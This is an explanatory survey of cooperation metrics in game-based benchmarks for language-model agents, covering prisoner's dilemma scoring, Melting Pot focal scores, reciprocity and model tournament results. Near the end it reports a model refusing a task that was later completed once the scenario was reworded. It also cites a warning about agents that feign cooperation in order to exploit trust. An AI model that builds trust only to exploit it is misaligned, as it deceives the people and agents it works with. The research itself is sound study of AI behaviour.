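# Cooperation metrics in benchmarks for language-model agents

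## Games with mixed motives and the ways to score cooperation

A cooperation metric measures how readily, or how successfully, an agent works with others whose interests differ from its own. Since 2023, researchers have computed such metrics for language-model agents by having them play games. For example, two models play a prisoner's dilemma, a handful share a fishery, or seven negotiate over territory on a map of Europe. There are several reasonable ways to score the moves and payoffs, and an agent can rank first on one score and last on another. Some benchmarks count cooperative moves. Others add up the whole group's earnings, look only at the earnings of the agent under test, or introduce a hostile player and measure how much it gains.

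A language model only produces text, so to play a game it needs code that describes the state of play, asks for a move, passes the answer to the game and reports back what happened. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this code a "harness" and defines a language-model agent as the model plus the harness. Both parts affect the score, since the harness determines what the model can remember of earlier rounds and how the rules are worded. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) identifies three such choices that studies of cooperation report inconsistently and seldom test: the format of the agent's persona, the wording of the instructions, and the form in which past rounds are presented to the model. One of its experiments keeps the payoffs fixed and changes only the labels, from "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "cooperate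 fairly" and "exploit".

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller, for example, both want a deal but disagree about the price. Such games fall between chess, where one player's win is the other's loss, and the card game Hanabi, where all players share a single score. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative.

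Social dilemmas are the mixed-motive games with the sharpest conflict. Each player gains by defecting, but all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes this as a tension between individual and collective rationality.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known social dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. More than a thousand articles about it appeared in the 1960s and 1970s alone, by an estimate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, the payoffs (own first, the other player's second) are:

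| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more (here, one point more) whatever the other player does. But cooperating gives the other player two more points than defecting would (2 instead of 0 if the other cooperates, 3 instead of 1 if the other defects). If both players defect, each earns 1, when each could have earned 2 had both cooperated.

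Current language models choose the dominant move. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses these payoffs, had six recent models play the game once, alongside three other social dilemmas. The models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they used extended reasoning.

When the game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The classic way to do so is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated game around 1980, and tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won both.

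### What each metric computes

In a game of $T$ rounds among $n$ players, $a_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s move in round $t$, and $u_{i,t}$ is the resulting payoff to that player.

The cooperation rate is the share of an agent's moves that are the cooperative move:

$$\text{cooperation rate}_i = \frac{\text{number of rounds in which } a_{i,t} = C}{T}$$

The cooperation rate can be calculated without payoffs, but someone must first label which moves are cooperative. This is easy in a prisoner's dilemma and harder in other games, such as a fishing game where someone must decide how many tonnes count as a cooperative catch. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* notes that in richer games, cooperativeness may be a matter of degree and may vary over time.

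Individual return is what the agent itself collects,

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_{i,t},$$

and some benchmarks divide it by $T$ to get an average payoff per round. What the others earned does not enter the formula.

Collective return pools the payoffs of all players, usually as the sum $\sum_i R_i$ or as that sum divided by $n$. A sum is indifferent to who gets what. Nash welfare multiplies the payoffs instead:

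$$W^{\text{Nash}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

The sum and the product of the players' returns can rank the same two outcomes differently. If a player who always cooperates meets one who always defects for ten rounds, the returns are 0 and 30, so the sum is 30 and the product is 0. If two constant defectors meet, each earns 10, so the sum drops to 20 while the product rises to 100. The first match is therefore better by the sum but has the lowest possible score by the product. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, uses the product. Its general formula first subtracts from each player's payoff a baseline for that player, called the "disagreement point", which is set to zero in the paper's experiments. The baseline has to be low enough that no factor turns negative, since two negative factors would multiply to a misleadingly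 positive number.

Exploitability is how much a player can gain by abandoning the strategy that all the others follow. With $u(x, s)$ for the return to a player who uses strategy $x$ while everyone else uses $s$,

$$E(s) = \max_{x}\, u(x, s) - u(s, s).$$

When this is zero, nobody can do better by switching alone, so everyone playing $s$ is a Nash equilibrium. The name is slightly misleading because the formula measures the deviator's gain, and the victims' loss can be much larger or smaller. The maximum gain is also hard to compute outside toy games because it is taken over every possible strategy. Mukobi and colleagues therefore built specific exploiting agents and measured their gains. Such an estimate can miss a more profitable deviation that nobody has tried.

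All of these scores depend on which other agents are playing. In self-play, copies of the same agent play together, while in cross-play different agents do. In fully cooperative games, self-play scores can overstate how well an agent cooperates with others. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired agents that played Hanabi well with their training partners with agents from separate runs of the same training method. The new pairs failed to coordinate, apparently because each run had settled on its own conventions. Researchers usually summarize such results in a square table with a score for every pairing, including each agent with itself on the diagonal. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) takes the mean of the diagonal as the self-play score and the mean of the remaining cells as the cross-play score, and treats a large gap between them as a sign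 that the agents rely on conventions that unfamiliar partners do not share.

### Three strategies over ten rounds

Three simple strategies are enough to show how the metrics differ. Suppose always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat each play ten rounds against every strategy, including their own. Most of the matches are easy to score. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 20 each, and two who defect throughout earn 10 each. Always-defect earns 30 against always-cooperate, which earns nothing. Tit-for-tat never defects against always-cooperate or its own copy, so both players earn 20 in those matches.

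That leaves tit-for-tat against always-defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and earns 0 to the other's 3. From the second round on it copies the defection it has just met, and both players earn 1 in each of the nine rounds that remain. The match ends 9 to 12. The returns to the strategy named at the left are then:

| | vs always-cooperate | vs always-defect | vs tit-for-tat | Average |
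|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 20 | 0 | 20 | 13.3 |
| **Always-defect** | 30 | 10 | 12 | 17.3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 9 | 20 | 16.3 |

Tit-for-tat cooperated ten times against always-cooperate, once against always-defect and ten times against its copy, so its cooperation rate is 21 out of 30 moves, or 70%. By construction, always-cooperate's rate is 100% and always-defect's is 0%.

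Exploitability depends on how much the best deviation gains against a copy of the strategy. Against always-cooperate, the best deviation is to defect in every round, which earns 30 points instead of 20, a gain of 10. Against always-defect, no deviation gains anything, because each cooperative move loses a point. Against tit-for-tat, the best deviation is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This earns 18 plus 3, or 21 points instead of 20. Defecting earlier also gains one point, but loses at least as much in the next round, when tit-for-tat retaliates.

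| Metric | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Average individual return | 13.3 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| Average joint return of both players | 36.7 | 23.7 | 33.7 |
| Joint return in self-play (sum) | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Nash welfare in self-play (product) | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Exploitability (lower is better) | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Always-defect ranks first by individual return, followed by tit-for-tat and then always-cooperate. The order reverses when the strategies are ranked by cooperation rate or by the average joint return of the pairs that included each strategy. Self-play scores do not distinguish always-cooperate from tit-for-tat, because the two behave differently only when someone defects. Always-defect is the worst strategy for the group by every measure, but it has a perfect exploitability score because it never cooperates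 and so gives opponents nothing to exploit.

The individual ranking also depends on which agents are in the tournament. Always-defect comes first because it earned 30 points against always-cooperate. Without always-cooperate, always-defect averages 11, while tit-for-tat averages 14.5 and wins. This is one reason Tewolde and colleagues also rate agents after letting the more successful ones spread through the population. The gap between self-play and cross-play is also unusual here, since always-defect earns 10 against itself but averages 21 against the other two. Doing well with unfamiliar partners is evidence of robust coordination in Hanabi, but in a social dilemma it may just mean that the partners were generous.

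Tit-for-tat misses a perfect exploitability score by one point only because both players know that round ten is the last. If each round instead had at least an even chance of being followed by another, defecting against tit-for-tat would gain one point now but lose at least one point later in expectation, leaving no net gain. Tewolde and colleagues end their repeated games by a random draw of this sort, because rational cooperation depends on the players not knowing when the game will stop.

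An agent that defects only in the last of ten rounds is also hard to score. Against tit-for-tat, it has a cooperation rate of 90% but beats its partner 21 to 18. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), who present *M3-BENCH*, a suite of 24 mixed-motive games, warn that an agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit the trust it has built, and that a benchmark that measures only cooperation rates or final payoffs may wrongly classify such an agent as genuinely prosocial.

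### Melting Pot and the score of the focal agent

The choice between scoring the agent and scoring the group arose before language-model benchmarks, in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a suite of small simulated worlds for two to sixteen players. Designers could train their agents in a world as much as they liked, and the agents were then tested with players they had never met. The scored agents are called focal agents, and the other players form the background population.

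Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the focal agents alone. If $m$ of the $N$ players are focal, and $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, then

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i R_i .$$

An average over the whole group would drop the $c_i$ and divide by $N$. The difference matters most in what the suite calls visitor mode, where focal agents are the minority. A focal agent that gains at its neighbours' expense loses nothing in the score unless they retaliate. Of the three strategies, always-defect averages 17.3 while its partners average 6.3. The partners of always-cooperate average 23.3. In resident mode, where focal agents are the majority, they mostly meet each other, so a population of defectors lowers its own average. The focal score is then closer to a score for the group.

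*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) leaves the background players out of its main metric so that the same metric works across the whole suite, which includes purely competitive games as well as mixed ones. In a zero-sum game, the total return of all players is always zero, however they play. The paper recommends the average return of the background players as a secondary measure of side effects, because it may indicate how trained agents would affect people.

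The original experiments show that the two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms to train selfish agents, which maximised their own reward, and "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards during training. On the focal score, the prosocial agents did worse overall. In some games they matched the selfish agents in self-play, but their performance fell to nearly random in the tests because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them. On the secondary measure the prosocial agents did better, since background players earned more on average when playing with them. Both patterns had exceptions. In *Clean Up*, where someone has to stop harvesting berries to clean a polluted river, only prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than chance.

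Language-model benchmarks inherited the split between focal and background players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) kept this split for a 2024 contest. It scored agents individually, in settings designed so that an agent should do well only by finding gains that others share.

### Willingness and skill

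The same result in a payoff table can have different causes. Two agents that both defect may not have wanted to cooperate, or may have wanted to and failed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction, in which cooperation depends on how much agents want it and whether their abilities and circumstances make it possible.

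How much models cooperate depends heavily on the conditions of the game. The models that defected in every one-shot game in *CoopEval* reached far more cooperative outcomes when Tewolde and colleagues let them sign contracts or delegate their move to a mediator. Their 0% cooperation rate in the plain game was therefore poor evidence that they could not cooperate. It is not obviously evidence of ill will either, because defection is the dominant move.

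The opposite mistake is to infer cooperative intent from cooperative moves. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that an agent that is bad at pursuing its goals may cooperate because it has not worked out that defecting would serve them better. Such cooperation would be falsely reassuring, because it could disappear as the agent becomes more competent. She adds that the classic games probably appear in the models' training data, so a model may be repeating a familiar answer. These concerns apply most to the high cooperation rates of the weaker models from 2023 and 2024. The uniform defection in *CoopEval* is consistent with both concerns but does not show which one explains the earlier results.

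Self-play scores are harder to interpret because the players are copies. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* raises the possibility that agents sometimes cooperate because they are largely duplicates. Theories of rational choice differ on when an agent should cooperate with its own copy, and an agent that does so may not cooperate with a stranger. A high joint return in self-play may therefore overstate the agent's willingness to cooperate with strangers and its skill at doing so.

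Mukobi and colleagues define cooperative capabilities as skills that help agents achieve goals they share with others, such as spotting a plan that leaves everyone better off or designing an agreement that the parties have reason to keep. They measure these skills by whether agents achieve high joint welfare while leaving little to gain from deviating. Always-cooperate leaves too much to gain from deviating, while always-defect produces too little joint welfare. Tit-for-tat nearly meets both criteria, with a joint self-play return of 40 and an exploitability of 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation applies similar criteria to agents' propensities. It distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, arguing that few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, and looks for tendencies that still lead to mutual benefit when exploiters are present.

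## Repeated prisoner's dilemma tests: cooperative moves, points and wins

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma test, a language model plays many rounds against the same partner. Researchers have scored its play by the share of cooperative moves, the points earned, the number of opponents beaten, and the number of copies of its strategy left after successful strategies have multiplied at the expense of the rest.

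### How a test runs

The code sends the model a prompt with the rules, the record of play so far and a request for the next move. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) used this format with OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After each round, the code added both players' moves and scores to the record and sent the prompt again. The moves were called F and J so that words like "defect" would not influence the model's choices. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) calls the moves blue and yellow. Its prompt tells the model that it is a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies and that its only aim is to maximise its total points.

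The usual payoffs come from Axelrod's tournaments. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses these values in a tournament between language models and 240 classical strategies. Gao and Raffo give a lone defector 4 points instead of 5.

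The result can depend on how much of the game's history the model sees. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 play 100 rounds against an opponent that always defects. Llama 2 switched to steady defection within five to ten rounds. It kept defecting to the end when the prompt included only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt included the full history, it soon drifted back towards cooperation and cooperated all the time after round 50. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did not show this effect. Fontana and colleagues used a ten-round history for all three models. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the state of play, because strange moves could reflect either a strategy or a misunderstanding. The models answered most questions with 80% to 100% accuracy, though Llama 2 needed running totals in the prompt because it was bad at calculating them.

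Akata and colleagues ran ten-round games and treated the number of rounds as known to the players. Selfish players defect in a known last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Since round nine then can't affect round ten, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, predicts defection all the way back to the first round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by ending each match at random. After every round, the match stops with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament, and the prompt states that probability.

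The opponents may be scripts, other models or copies of the same model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. Sixteen mostly smaller models played against one another, their own copies and a set of scripts, while nine frontier models played only against the scripts. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write whole strategies in plain language instead of choosing single moves. GPT-4o then turned these strategies into Python programs that played the games.

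| Study | Length of a match | Opponents | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | 10 rounds, known | GPT models, simple scripts | Points as a share of the maximum, defection rate |
| Fontana and colleagues | 100 rounds | Random movers | Cooperation rate, behavioural traits |
| Willis and colleagues | 1,000 rounds | Other written strategies | Points, survival |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Random end, odds announced | Ten classical strategies, other models | Points, survival, conditional cooperation |
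| Singh and colleagues | 50 rounds, or a 5% chance of ending each round | 240 classical strategies | Wins, lead in points |
| Affonso | 10 rounds, announced | Scripts, and for smaller models each other | Cooperation rate, conditional cooperation |
| Gao and Raffo | 100 rounds, announced only as "many" | Apparently copies | Cooperation rate, points |

### Counting cooperative moves

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana and colleagues tested language models against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They varied that probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each setting. Llama 2 hardly cooperated until its opponent cooperated more than 40% of the time, and its rate rose most steeply when the opponent's was between 60% and 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds against opponents that defected more often, and never reached full cooperation, even with an opponent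 that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated, in which case its rate was nearly 100%.

Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more cooperative than people, using earlier published experiments for the human comparison. But the models played against an opponent that moved at random, which is an odd choice for a test of cooperation. The opponent's next move does not depend on what the model does, so defecting earns more points in every round, however often the opponent cooperates. The prompt asked for as many points as possible in the long run, so once a model had enough evidence that its opponent was not responding to its moves, cooperating more often meant playing worse.

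Gao and Raffo compare five small open models with human data that Montero-Porras and colleagues published in 2022. With a fixed partner, people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds. With partners who changed from round to round, they cooperated in 28.5%, as one would expect when a defector will not be around to face retaliation. Most of the models were more cooperative than people, and they did not respond to the change of partners in the human way:

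- Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions.
- Gemma 7B went from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, the largest drop of any model.
- Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both.
- Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one.
- Phi Mini rose from 28% to 50%, so with a fixed partner it was well below the human rate.

Qwen cooperated in every round and earned 300 points in 100 rounds, or 3 per round, which is possible only if its partner also cooperated every time. Because Qwen never met a defection, the results can't distinguish always-cooperate from tit-for-tat. A constant defector would earn 400 points from an unconditional cooperator and 103 from tit-for-tat, but no such opponent took part.

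The same applies to the comparison of points. With changing partners, all five models earned more than the human average of 157 points. People in that condition faced other people, who defected most of the time, whereas the models faced partners that cooperated about as often as they did. Each model played each condition only once, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

### Points and wins

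A player can beat every opponent and still finish last on points. With the usual payoffs, two players who make the same move in a round earn the same, and their scores move apart only when one exploits the other. If player 1 exploits player 2 in $n_{DC}$ rounds and suffers exploitation in $n_{CD}$ rounds, the final gap is

$$R_1 - R_2 = 5\,(n_{DC} - n_{CD}).$$

A player wins a match by exploiting its opponent more often than it is exploited. Always-defect is never exploited, so it cannot lose. Tit-for-tat cannot win because it falls 5 points behind each time its opponent starts a run of defections, and it can recover at most those 5 points when the opponent goes back to cooperating.

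Suppose one constant defector and three tit-for-tat players meet in a tournament of 50-round matches. The defector beats each of the others 54 to 49, for three wins and 162 points. Each tit-for-tat player draws 150–150 with the other two and loses to the defector, for no wins and 349 points. The defector ranks first by wins but last by points, with less than half the total of any other player.

Singh and colleagues report mainly wins. Their models gained an average advantage of 12.6 wins per round over the classical strategies, and their lead in points grew as the matches went on. Neither wins nor a lead in points can show mutual cooperation, because two players who cooperate throughout finish level. The paper also gives a payoff of 4.25 for models that cooperated in 81.4% of their moves, which is hard to use because it cannot be an average per round. A player earns at most 3 when it cooperates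 and 5 when it defects, so the highest possible average at that cooperation rate is about 3.37. The paper does not name the models, and it describes them in one place as slower than humans to notice a change in the opponent's strategy and in another as faster. It is weak evidence for the claim that language models play on a par with tit-for-tat.

Willis and colleagues provide a cleaner case. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each kind for each of three prompt styles. In the style they call Refine, the model criticises its first draft and rewrites it. GPT-4o's Refine strategies earned these average points per round against each kind of opponent:

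| Opponent | Aggressive strategies | Cooperative strategies | Neutral strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.57 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| **Neutral** | 2.63 | 2.99 | 2.97 |

Aggressive strategies outscored cooperative opponents by 2.57 points to 2.53 and neutral opponents by 2.63 to 2.55. But against every kind of opponent, they earned fewer points than cooperative or neutral strategies did. Aggressive strategies therefore suit users who want to outscore each opponent rather than earn the most points.

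Without the rewriting step, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies were harsher. They beat cooperative ones by 2.09 to 1.55, but both sides scored far below the 3.00 that two cooperative strategies each earned together. Against aggressive opponents, they also did better than cooperative strategies (1.81 against 1.55). Claude's aggressive strategies did badly by either measure with this simpler prompt. They barely beat cooperative opponents, 1.42 to 1.41, and lost to neutral ones.

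### Survival under selection

Willis and colleagues used a selection process to turn points into population shares. They started with 12 players, who all played one another. They then copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its points, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. They repeated this until only one attitude remained, and ran the process 100 times for each set-up. If attitude made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population, so one that started with four of the 12 players should win a third of the runs.

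Aggression did worse, taking over from equal starting numbers in 14% of runs with GPT-4o's simplest prompt, 19% with Refine, and 4% and 16% with Claude's strategies. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, GPT-4o's simplest prompt led to an aggressive population in 66% of runs, about the rate expected by chance. The harsher strategies' advantage against other harsh strategies matters here, because a cooperative player in a mostly aggressive population has few partners worth cooperating with.

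Willis and colleagues then added noise by giving each move a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. Two players who always tried to cooperate would still earn 2.89 points per round, so the flips themselves lower scores less than the retaliation they set off. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell from 3.00 to 2.62 against each other, and Claude's from 2.99 to 2.07. Claude did much better (2.51) when the prompt described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, before introducing the game.

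Noise usually helped aggressive strategies survive, even though with noise they earned no more than the other kinds against any opponent. With the Refine prompt and equal starting numbers, their share of wins rose from 19% to 28% for GPT-4o and from 16% to 37% for Claude. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise masks aggression, since a victim cannot tell an attack from an accident. Noise also narrowed the gaps in points, which leaves more to chance. Chance alone could explain Claude's 37%, which is close to a third.

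The tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros select more strongly. They began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classical strategies and two language models. After each phase, the number of copies $N$ of a strategy changed with its average points per move, $F$, compared with the average over all strategies, $\bar{F}$:

$$N' = N \left(\frac{F}{\bar{F}}\right)^2$$

The results were then rounded and adjusted to keep the total at 24. A strategy that earned 20% more than the average grew by 44% before rounding, and one that earned 20% less shrank by 36%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the outcomes were:

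| Chance that the match ends after a round | Cooperation rate, GPT-4o mini | Cooperation rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Final copies, GPT-4o mini | Final copies, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% | 0 | 16 |

GPT-4o mini cooperated more than Gemini in all three tournaments, but it finished ahead of Gemini in one, level with it in another, and extinct in the third. The payoffs explain why the third tournament was different. A player who exploits a cooperative partner gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3), but loses 2 points in each remaining round (1 instead of 3) if the partner then defects for good. The expected number of further rounds is nine when the chance of ending after each round is 10%, three when it is 25%, and a third of a round when it is 75%, so the expected loss is 18, 6 or about 0.7 points.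 The loss is smaller than the gain only at 75%, the setting in which Gemini stopped cooperating.

Average points barely reflected the result of the 75% tournament, where Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.171. Survival depended on how each did relative to the other strategies in the same phase, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. Gemini's lead of sixteen copies to none is large, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so GPT-4o mini's single extra copy in the 10% tournament could easily be luck.

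### Reciprocity or indiscriminate niceness

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini's play in the 75% tournament as a collapse into unconditional cooperation, but their figures suggest that it usually retaliated when it had the chance. It cooperated 95.7% of the time among defectors, but only 16.7% of the time after a round in which its partner had exploited it. They count five retaliations, so there were apparently only six such occasions. Most matches ended before it could retaliate, and its mistake was to cooperate in first rounds that were usually also the last.

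Conditional cooperation rates separate these cases. They give the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and the probability after the partner has defected. Affonso subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{reciprocity} = P(C \mid \text{partner cooperated}) - P(C \mid \text{partner defected})$$

Tit-for-tat scores 1 (or 100 percentage points). Always-cooperate and always-defect both score 0, because neither pays any attention to the partner.

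When hardly anyone defects, models that respond very differently to being exploited can have nearly the same overall cooperation rate. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran one tournament with only three language models, a script that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a random player. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 95.8% of its moves, GPT-4o mini in 95.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 92.5%. After being exploited, Claude cooperated again 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini ended with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude was the most forgiving model but did not do worst, though it is hard to say why from a single run.

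A low cooperation rate can mislead in the same way, because a model that is retaliating can look simply hostile. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with mostly friendly partners, but rarely defected first. Its play most resembled grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good. Against a partner that cooperates at random 95% of the time, grim trigger would cooperate in only about 20 of 100 rounds, because the partner's first defection comes after about 20 rounds on average. None of the three models they tested was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once, the combination that makes tit-for-tat successful.

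Akata and colleagues tested forgiveness directly, with a script that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. After that first defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the units of payment made no difference. When told in advance exactly what the script would do, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against such an opponent. But when the prompt included a sentence saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three.

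The strategies Willis and colleagues collected also suggest reciprocity. Requests for cooperation mostly produced variations on tit-for-tat. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated in nearly every round with one another, but in only 37% of rounds with aggressive opponents.

Affonso's figures extend the comparison to models from late 2025 and early 2026. All are percentages, except that reciprocity is in percentage points:

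| Model | Overall cooperation | After cooperation | After defection | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 63.4 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 27.9 |
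| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The most cooperative of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.6, is also the most reciprocal and almost never cooperates with a partner that has just defected, so high cooperation rates in this study do not come from cooperating indiscriminately. The link between cooperation and reciprocity is less consistent in the middle of the table. Claude Haiku 4.5, Ministral 14B and DeepSeek R1 all cooperated in somewhat under 40% of their moves, but Haiku distinguished sharply between cooperating and defecting partners, while the other two did so only weakly. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, a pattern that matches no known strategy and that an opponent could exploit by defecting.

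### Which differences persist in newer models

In the 2025 tournaments, OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's. Affonso tested the same two advanced models and found the same order, with GPT-4o mini cooperating in 50.3% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5%. The order reversed for their successors, with GPT-5 Mini at 6.3% and Gemini 3 Flash at 56.8%.

Affonso describes a steady decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models and a steady rise among Google's. The larger models follow these trends less closely. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7% of its moves, GPT-5.3 in 23.0% and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in only 35.7%. Each rate comes from 56 to 90 games and could be off by several points, but not by enough to make the trends smooth. Affonso also finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size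 or generation does. Knowing the developer is useful for predicting the rates of Anthropic's four frontier models, which all fall between 69.0% and 71.5%, but of little use for OpenAI's eight models, which range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

Some habits have persisted even though overall cooperation rates have changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was unforgiving in the 2025 tournaments, and all three Gemini 3 models cooperate less than 3% of the time after a defection. Claude models, however, are no longer lenient. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6% of the time after being exploited and 39.7% after a round in which both players had defected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates about 5% of the time in either case. The prompts and games differed between the studies, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

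Comparisons between Affonso's larger and smaller models need more care, because the larger ones played only against scripts. Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku 4.5's only 50%. If Haiku had kept its habits but its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, against 68% for Opus. Almost half of the gap between the two models therefore reflects how often their partners cooperated. That difference between partners comes partly from the choice of opponents and partly from Opus's own play, since a reciprocating script cooperates more with a player that cooperates.

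### Wording, payoffs and the last round

The description of the situation affected how models played in several of these studies. For example, framing the game as a trade negotiation helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet cope with noise. Willis and colleagues also tried a scenario in which academic researchers could hide findings from a colleague. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, but complied when they changed the setting to commercial engineering and kept the underlying game the same.

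The announced odds of the game ending affected models differently, as the 75% tournament showed. Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked for a short rationale with every move and had two language models classify a tenth of them. Across the tournaments, about 94% of the rationales from Google's models mentioned the time horizon, compared with about 76% of those from OpenAI's models. When the game had a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated less often if its rationale mentioned the horizon (62.5%) than if it did not (81.6%). Across all the tournaments, OpenAI's models cooperated more often when their rationales mentioned the horizon (91.0%) than when they did not (83.7%). This is only a correlation, but it fits with one rationale in which GPT-4o mini argued that continued cooperation could build trust, even though the game had a 75% chance of ending at once.

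Payoff values also determine whether the "cooperative" move is best for the pair. Affonso's ten cooperation games include four prisoner's dilemmas, one of which raises the exploiter's payoff from 5 to 7. In that game, two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 they would get from always cooperating, but their cooperation rate would be only 50%. Singh and colleagues rule out this advantage by requiring the exploiter's and victim's payoffs to add up to less than twice what each player earns from mutual cooperation. Affonso's overall rates pool all ten games, which also include public goods games and a shared resource, so they do not show how models responded to the higher payoff for exploitation.

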